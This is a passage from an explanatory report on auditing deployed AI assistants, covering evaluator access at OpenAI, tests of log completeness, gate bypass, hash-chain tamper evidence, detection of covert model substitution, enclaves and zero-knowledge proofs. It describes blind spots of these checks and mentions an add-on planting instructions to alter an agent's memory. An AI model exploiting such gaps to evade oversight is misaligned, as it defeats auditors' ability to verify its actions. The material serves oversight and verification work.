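OpenAI also has some control over who investigates and what they see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo Research on the grounds that sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. In October, METR had called for access to code, including training code, and infrastructure comparable to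 what an employee studying similar questions would have.

The new publication rules are better than the summer's. In the summer, METR and Redwood had to let OpenAI redact their public summary and, CNA reports, could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI received the full 61-page report. Under the new terms, as thezvi quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo Research's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

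Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal, so readers would know that evidence was missing but not what it was.

Several former OpenAI safety researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after such a promise. But OpenAI had no legal obligation to admit anyone, and it describes the agreements as a first phase and says that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI ties the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary September agreement that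 calls for independent assessment of safety controls. They may well satisfy the Accord, but they do not provide employee-like access.

Anthropic pledged employee-level access before OpenAI did, and in September it announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's evaluators could still be better or worse placed than OpenAI's, depending on the same terms: whom Accenture's staff can interview without permission, whether they choose their own samples, what Anthropic can withhold, and whether they can publish an unfavourable finding.

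### What confidentiality justifies

Developers have good reasons to protect some of this information. CNA reports that developers fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several developers might do so unintentionally. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help someone plan a cyberattack, and details of a safety filter could help someone evade it. Supervising visiting evaluators also takes time from the staff who know the systems best.

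Most of these risks come from leaks, and developers can reduce them without withholding information from the auditor. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that let an auditor run any analysis on a model without copying its weights. They also suggest that the auditor could develop the analysis on a mock model and the developer could run it on the real one. For unrestricted access, the auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement, much as nuclear inspectors and financial auditors do. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

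Escorts and company-owned devices, as in the summer pilot, are reasonable by this standard. A list of approved interviewees is harder to justify as a way to protect confidentiality, because an assessor who can already see unreleased models would learn few more trade secrets by choosing whom to interview. The list does protect OpenAI from unwelcome findings, whether or not that is its purpose.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them can prepare the model for them. AVERI, an auditing institute that Brundage leads, has run a pilot to address this. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind staff say that Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. They expect this secrecy to matter most for cybersecurity tests and government evaluations.

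From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A summary should state what access the auditor had in reaching each conclusion. "We found no attempts at subversion" is a much stronger finding if the auditor sampled from all internal use than if the developer supplied the cases.

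## How to verify that the information is complete and true

Even with extensive access, an auditor may be reading a record that is incomplete or inaccurate. Three tests can detect these problems. A firm should run them in order from least to most effort, because there is no point in looking for missing entries if the record's format has no field for the approver.

### Testing the record

The first test is to run every rule on a sample of stored records and count the undecidable verdicts, where the record does not show whether the system met the rule. For example, staff at the office assistant's firm might apply R3 to 200 payments above 1,000 euros and find 14 undecidable. If nine of those lack a request number and five lack an approval time, the firm knows which two faults to fix. The sample should include retries, late approvals and payments around midnight, because these are the most likely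 to leave odd records.

This test finds missing fields but not missing entries, because nobody can sample a payment that the software never logged. It also can't find false entries, because a record with an invented approval still gets a result of "comply".

In the second test, staff perform actions whose details they know and look for each one in the record. They might have the assistant pay 1,234.56 euros to a test supplier at 14:03, then check that the log has an entry with the right amount, recipient and time. If the log misses a share p of all actions, the chance that it captures every one of n test actions is:

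(1 − p)ⁿ

If the log misses 1% of such actions, the chance that it records all of 300 test actions is about 4.9%. So if none of the 300 is missing, staff can say with 95% confidence that the log misses at most about 1% of such actions. For any large number n of test actions, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If one of the 300 is missing, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

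The bound holds only if the test actions resemble real ones. Suppose the log drops every payment that the software has to retry. If retries make up 2% of real payments but none of the tests, the tests will find no missing entries even though the log misses 2% of payments. Staff should therefore copy the mix of real traffic and spread the tests over ordinary days and accounts. A firm that wants a 1% bound for payments and another for emails needs 300 tests of each. A 1% bound still allows up to 100 missing entries in a month with 10,000 payments.

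The third test looks for those entries directly, by reconciling the log with a record that the assistant does not control. If the bank's ledger has 10,000 payments for March and the log has 9,962, at least 38 payments are missing from the log. Staff need to match the payments one by one, because missing and extra entries cancel out in the totals. If 12 of the log's entries were for payments that the bank refused, 50 payments in the ledger would have no entry, although the totals differ by only 38.

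In the simpler case, every log entry matches a payment and 38 payments are left over. Finance staff may have made 31 of them by hand on the bank's website, and a time-zone difference may have put five under 1 April in the log. The other two are unexplained and deserve more attention than the 99.62% coverage, which looks excellent.

| Action | Record outside the assistant's control | What that record lacks |
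|---|---|---|
| Payment | The bank's ledger | Approvals, blocked attempts |
| Email | The mail gateway's log | Drafts that the gate stopped |
| Reading customer data | The database's own access log | The reason for the query |
| Call to the model | The provider's bill, by number of tokens | The text |

Reconciliation covers every real action of a given kind, so it has no sampling error. But blocked attempts and approvals usually leave no record outside the firm, so the firm has to rely on test actions for those. The log and the record it is compared with must also come from separate sources. If the assistant's own software exports the ledger, the ledger could easily be missing the same payments as the log.

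### Whether every action passes through the gate

The two unexplained payments may never have gone through the gate, which would be worse than a faulty log. James Anderson's 1972 study of computer security for the US Air Force set three conditions for a mechanism that controls access: nobody can tamper with it, every access goes through it, and it is small enough to test thoroughly. Security engineers call the second condition complete mediation.

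*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to tool calls. It calls for a check each time an agent uses a tool, instead of a broad credential issued at the start that the agent can use freely. Based on a review of 89 sources, it identifies enforcement at each tool call and limits on accumulated actions, such as R2, as the two main unresolved gaps.

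A firm can test for complete mediation by checking its configuration, its credentials and the effects of the assistant's actions. To check the configuration, staff list every route by which the assistant could cause an outside effect and confirm that each one passes through the gate. This test covers only the routes they list, and they can easily forget a tool that runs code or a second agent with its own tools.

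Staff check whose credentials the payment service accepts. Only the gate should hold a key that the service accepts directly, because an assistant with such a key could bypass the gate. To confirm that the assistant can't do this, staff use a test account to send a payment request straight to the service with the assistant's own credentials. The service must refuse the request.

The third test also reconciles two records, the bank's ledger and the gate's log. Each payment in the ledger that came from the assistant should match an "allow" decision in the log. A payment with no decision either went around the gate or passed through it without being logged, and a payment with a "block" decision means the block failed. This test can reveal a route that nobody listed, but only after a payment has gone through it. Large organisations have such gaps too. An outside review in 2026 found that agent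 actions could go unmonitored at a leading developer, according to a Reuters report in *The Straits Times*.

### Protecting entries against alteration

After the software writes a correct entry, somebody may change it and make it wrong before an auditor reads it. Nian and colleagues grade protection against this on a scale from 0 to 3. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any protection that would reveal tampering.

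| Level | Protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone who can write to the log can change it unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only storage, which refuses to delete or reorder entries | The auditor has to trust the storage and whoever administers it |
| 2 | A hash chain, which links each entry to the one before | Whoever controls the log can change an entry and rebuild the chain |
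| 3 | Digital signatures on entries or batches | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false version |

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and for a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from that entry and the previous entry's code.

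A toy function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the payment amount, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Calculation before dividing | Code | Code if entry 2 becomes 400 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 900 euros | 31 × 0 + 900 = 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2: 1,400 euros | 31 × 900 + 1,400 = 29,300 | 387 | 384 |
| 3: 250 euros | 31 × 387 + 250 = 12,247 | 283 | 190 |

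Say the payment of 1,400 euros had no approval, and somebody changes it to 400 euros, which needs none. The stored code of 387 no longer fits the entry. If the culprit replaces it with 384, the code of entry 3 no longer fits, so they have to replace that as well. The rebuilt chain is consistent, but it ends in 190. An auditor who received the code 283 before the change will notice the difference. (The toy function would be useless in practice, because a payment of 2,397 euros gives the same code as one of 1,400.)

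The latest code therefore has to go where the log's keeper cannot change it, for instance to the auditor every hour. A change made before the next code goes out can still go unnoticed. Without an outside copy, a chain protects mainly against accidents and careless intruders.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It lets an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that wrote it. If the operator holds the key, the signature protects the log from the assistant and intruders but not from the operator. The scale from 0 to 3 does not account for who holds the key or the latest code, so an auditor should ask about both before relying on a level.

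No level of protection reveals an event that the software never recorded. If the log had omitted the payment of 1,400 euros from the start, the chain would have two entries, with the codes 900 and 234. The auditor would have received 234, and every check would pass. Only a test action or the bank's ledger could reveal the omission. The chain also can't detect an approval that was already false when it was recorded.

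Protection against tampering has to begin when the software writes the log entry. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log later cannot show that nobody changed it before it was signed. If a firm first signs its logs on the day an investigation opens, the signatures can help detect only changes made after that.

The assistant's instructions, tools and memory need protecting as well as the log. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, and found an add-on containing instructions for the agent to modify a memory file that influences its later behaviour. If the firm logs a hash of all three at the start of each run and keeps the texts themselves, an auditor can confirm which versions were in use.

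### Whether the audited model is the one in service

A firm can hash a file that it holds, but a firm that rents its model never sees the weights. Its version records contain the name that the provider returned with each answer. That name is useful when the provider announces an update and worthless if the provider is hiding one. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call the hidden case model substitution, in which a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. They also consider providers that compress the model, substitute it for a random share of requests, or evade benchmark tests. (In Goyal and colleagues' experiment on substituted answers, by contrast, the right model answered the wrong input.)

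Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Their best test compares answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the matching tokens:

distance = average matches between two reference answers + average matches between two provider answers − 2 × average matches between one of each

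For example, if two reference answers share six tokens on average, two provider answers also share six, and a reference answer and a provider answer share five, the distance is 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. For identical models, the distance should be close to zero. Gao and colleagues drew both sets of answers from the reference model 1,000 times to measure how large the distance can get by chance, and set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

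The test used 25 prompts, each a fragment of Wikipedia to continue, with ten answers per prompt. Its median detection rate was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It was weak at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference that may not matter to most users. A harder version compared characters so that it could include models with different tokens. This version always detected a swap between unrelated models, but it detected a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which a provider would find most tempting, only 75% of the time.

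Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) for four Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. A 5% false-alarm rate would account for only one or two of these, so most of the differences are probably real. They do not prove fraud, because compression, a watermark or a settings mistake could also cause them.

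With a closed model, the firm has no trusted copy, but it can save answers from the week of the audit and compare new ones with them every month to check whether the model has changed since, which is often what the firm needs to know. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 12 monthly tests have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, so the firm should repeat any test that raises an alarm before accusing anyone.

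Newer work addresses harder cases. Honest providers serve the same model in different ways, so *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusts for a shift in temperature, the setting that controls how varied the answers are, and then counts the answers that remain unusual. It sets the alarm threshold using a range of legitimate configurations. This is a stricter standard than the one in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which counts a false alarm only when the honest provider uses the reference configuration. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) deals with a swap in the middle of a conversation, where the new model can pick up patterns from the old model's text. It has the official model continue the same conversation and compares the results.

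| Test | Case | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Every answer comes from an altered model | 77.4% (median), with 250 answers | 5%, by design | Under $1 |
| *API-TAIL* | 10% of answers come from another model | Succeeds with a few hundred requests | Within its limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints | Cents, plus a few minutes on a graphics processor (GPU) |
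| *Contagious Fingerprints* | The model changes during a conversation | 81% for closed models, 90% to 100% for models run locally | Apparently 5.6% | Several calls to the official model per test |

The low prices matter because a provider can change its model on any day. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from the first token of their answers, argues that continuous auditing of many endpoints has to cost cents. But even a daily test can't establish which model wrote a particular email last Tuesday. A provider that recognises the test prompts can also serve the right model only for those prompts.

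Secure hardware can link an answer to the model that produced it. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip hashes the software loaded into the enclave and signs the result with a key that nobody can extract, producing a signed statement called an attestation. If the provider runs the model in an enclave, it can send each answer with an attestation covering the hashes of the model, the prompt and the answer. The firm can store this attestation as the version entry in its log. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of services that resell access to models, reports that Cai and colleagues also evaluated this remedy. The remedy requires the provider's cooperation, which few dishonest resellers would offer.

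### Checking a claim without seeing the model or the data

An enclave can also run the audit itself, which keeps both the provider's weights and the auditor's test questions secret. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a procedure for two parties who do not trust each other:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. An enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key and attests to both.
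3. The provider and the auditor check the attestation, then send in the encrypted model, program and questions.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions.
5. When the model goes into service, another enclave checks that its hash matches the audited one before it answers users.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that they compressed to fit.

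| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The overhead of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction is for the ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support enclaves, but they had not built this, and at the time such enclaves could not span several GPUs. The accuracy figures also show that an attestation can prove a compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike, so the result describes the compressed version.

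All of this requires trusting the hardware maker, here Amazon. Researchers have found attacks on several kinds of enclave. The parties could run the audit on several makers' hardware and choose which attestation to believe. That would make a false result less likely, but it would also make a leak more likely, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the weights.

The same approach would work for R3. The firm would load its payment and approval entries, the auditor would load the program that checks them, and only the verdicts would come out. The auditor would have to compare the loaded log's hash with the one received earlier; otherwise, the firm could load an edited copy undetected. Marino and Lane call this kind of verification an open problem and list *Attestable Audits*, which Marino co-wrote, among the methods being explored.

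A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware maker. The provider publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then prove mathematically that the committed model gave a certain answer to a certain prompt. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the weights. However, producing the proof takes a lot of computing.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof took 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. The paper's own method checks only the values along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, but the proof discloses the weights on that path, which are a small part of the model.

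Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports on two much larger systems, his own and Anthropic's FlashProve.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 134.8 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
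| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | The whole reply, including the random choice of words | By default, one token |

At a public rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents, so an auditor could buy proofs for 500 test prompts of that length for about $32. Proving every answer in ordinary service would be far less attractive, because each proof takes about 50 times as long as computing the answer. Sable also suits only models whose weights are public, since Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model.

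FlashProve is the stronger system for closed models, but it proves less about each reply. It has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. It does not check random sampling, and a truncated reply passes as a shorter reply. This comparison comes from the developer of a rival system, so it warrants some caution.

Both systems also require the provider to replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary calculations can vary slightly between machines. In tests on Wikipedia text, the most likely token chosen by Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. A proof about the whole-number version therefore provides little evidence about a service that still runs the original.

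*FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends the approach to production services. Software has checked parts of its security argument, but the guarantees depend on stated cryptographic assumptions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to claims about training, on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Each 512-token challenge took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to prove. Committing to the weights took roughly another two minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model.

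Enclaves and proofs both show that a stated program ran on stated inputs, but not that the inputs were complete. If the firm's log lacks the two unexplained payments, even a valid proof of R3 will lack them too.

### A timed drill

Each of these tests checks one part of the chain from action to verdict, and the parts may still fail to work together. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete audit of a single deployed system. A firm can demonstrate one on a small scale by running a drill in which someone judges a past action from the record alone.

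1. Draw a past payment at random from the bank's ledger. A draw from the assistant's log could never pick a payment that the log misses.
2. Give the payment's date, amount and recipient to a person outside the team that runs the assistant, along with the rule and read access to the record.
3. Start the clock. The person may not ask the operating team anything.
4. Have a second person establish the true verdict separately, using any source, including the finance manager.

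For R3, most draws should come from payments above 1,000 euros, because anyone can clear a 20-euro payment by looking only at the amount. The audit's deadline should determine the time limit. If an auditor has 80 working hours each month for 40 disputed payments, the limit is two hours per payment.

The drill counts as a pass if all of these are true:

- The person reaches "comply" or "violate" within the limit.
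- The person can point to an entry for every condition the verdict depends on, and those entries pass the hash and signature checks.
- Nobody on the operating team helped.
- The second person reaches the same verdict.

The drill tests the record rather than the reader, so "undecidable" is a fail even when it is the correct reading of the record. A finding of "violate" can be a pass because the record was good enough to show the violation, though the firm then has to deal with it.

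If real violations are rare, a person who always answers "comply" will usually be right. The firm should therefore mix in some prepared cases without revealing which they are, such as the sample records for late and misdirected approvals that R3 requires. It should count these separately, because the 3/n bound applies only to the random draws. Five random draws a month come to 60 a year, and if all 60 pass, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%.

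A harder version leaves out one of the logs. Nian and colleagues suggest that every agent system should disclose what happens when logs are missing, and this version tests that directly. The firm should also keep the person's notes on where the time went. If most of the two hours went to finding the approval for a payment, the record probably needs a better link between payments and approvals.
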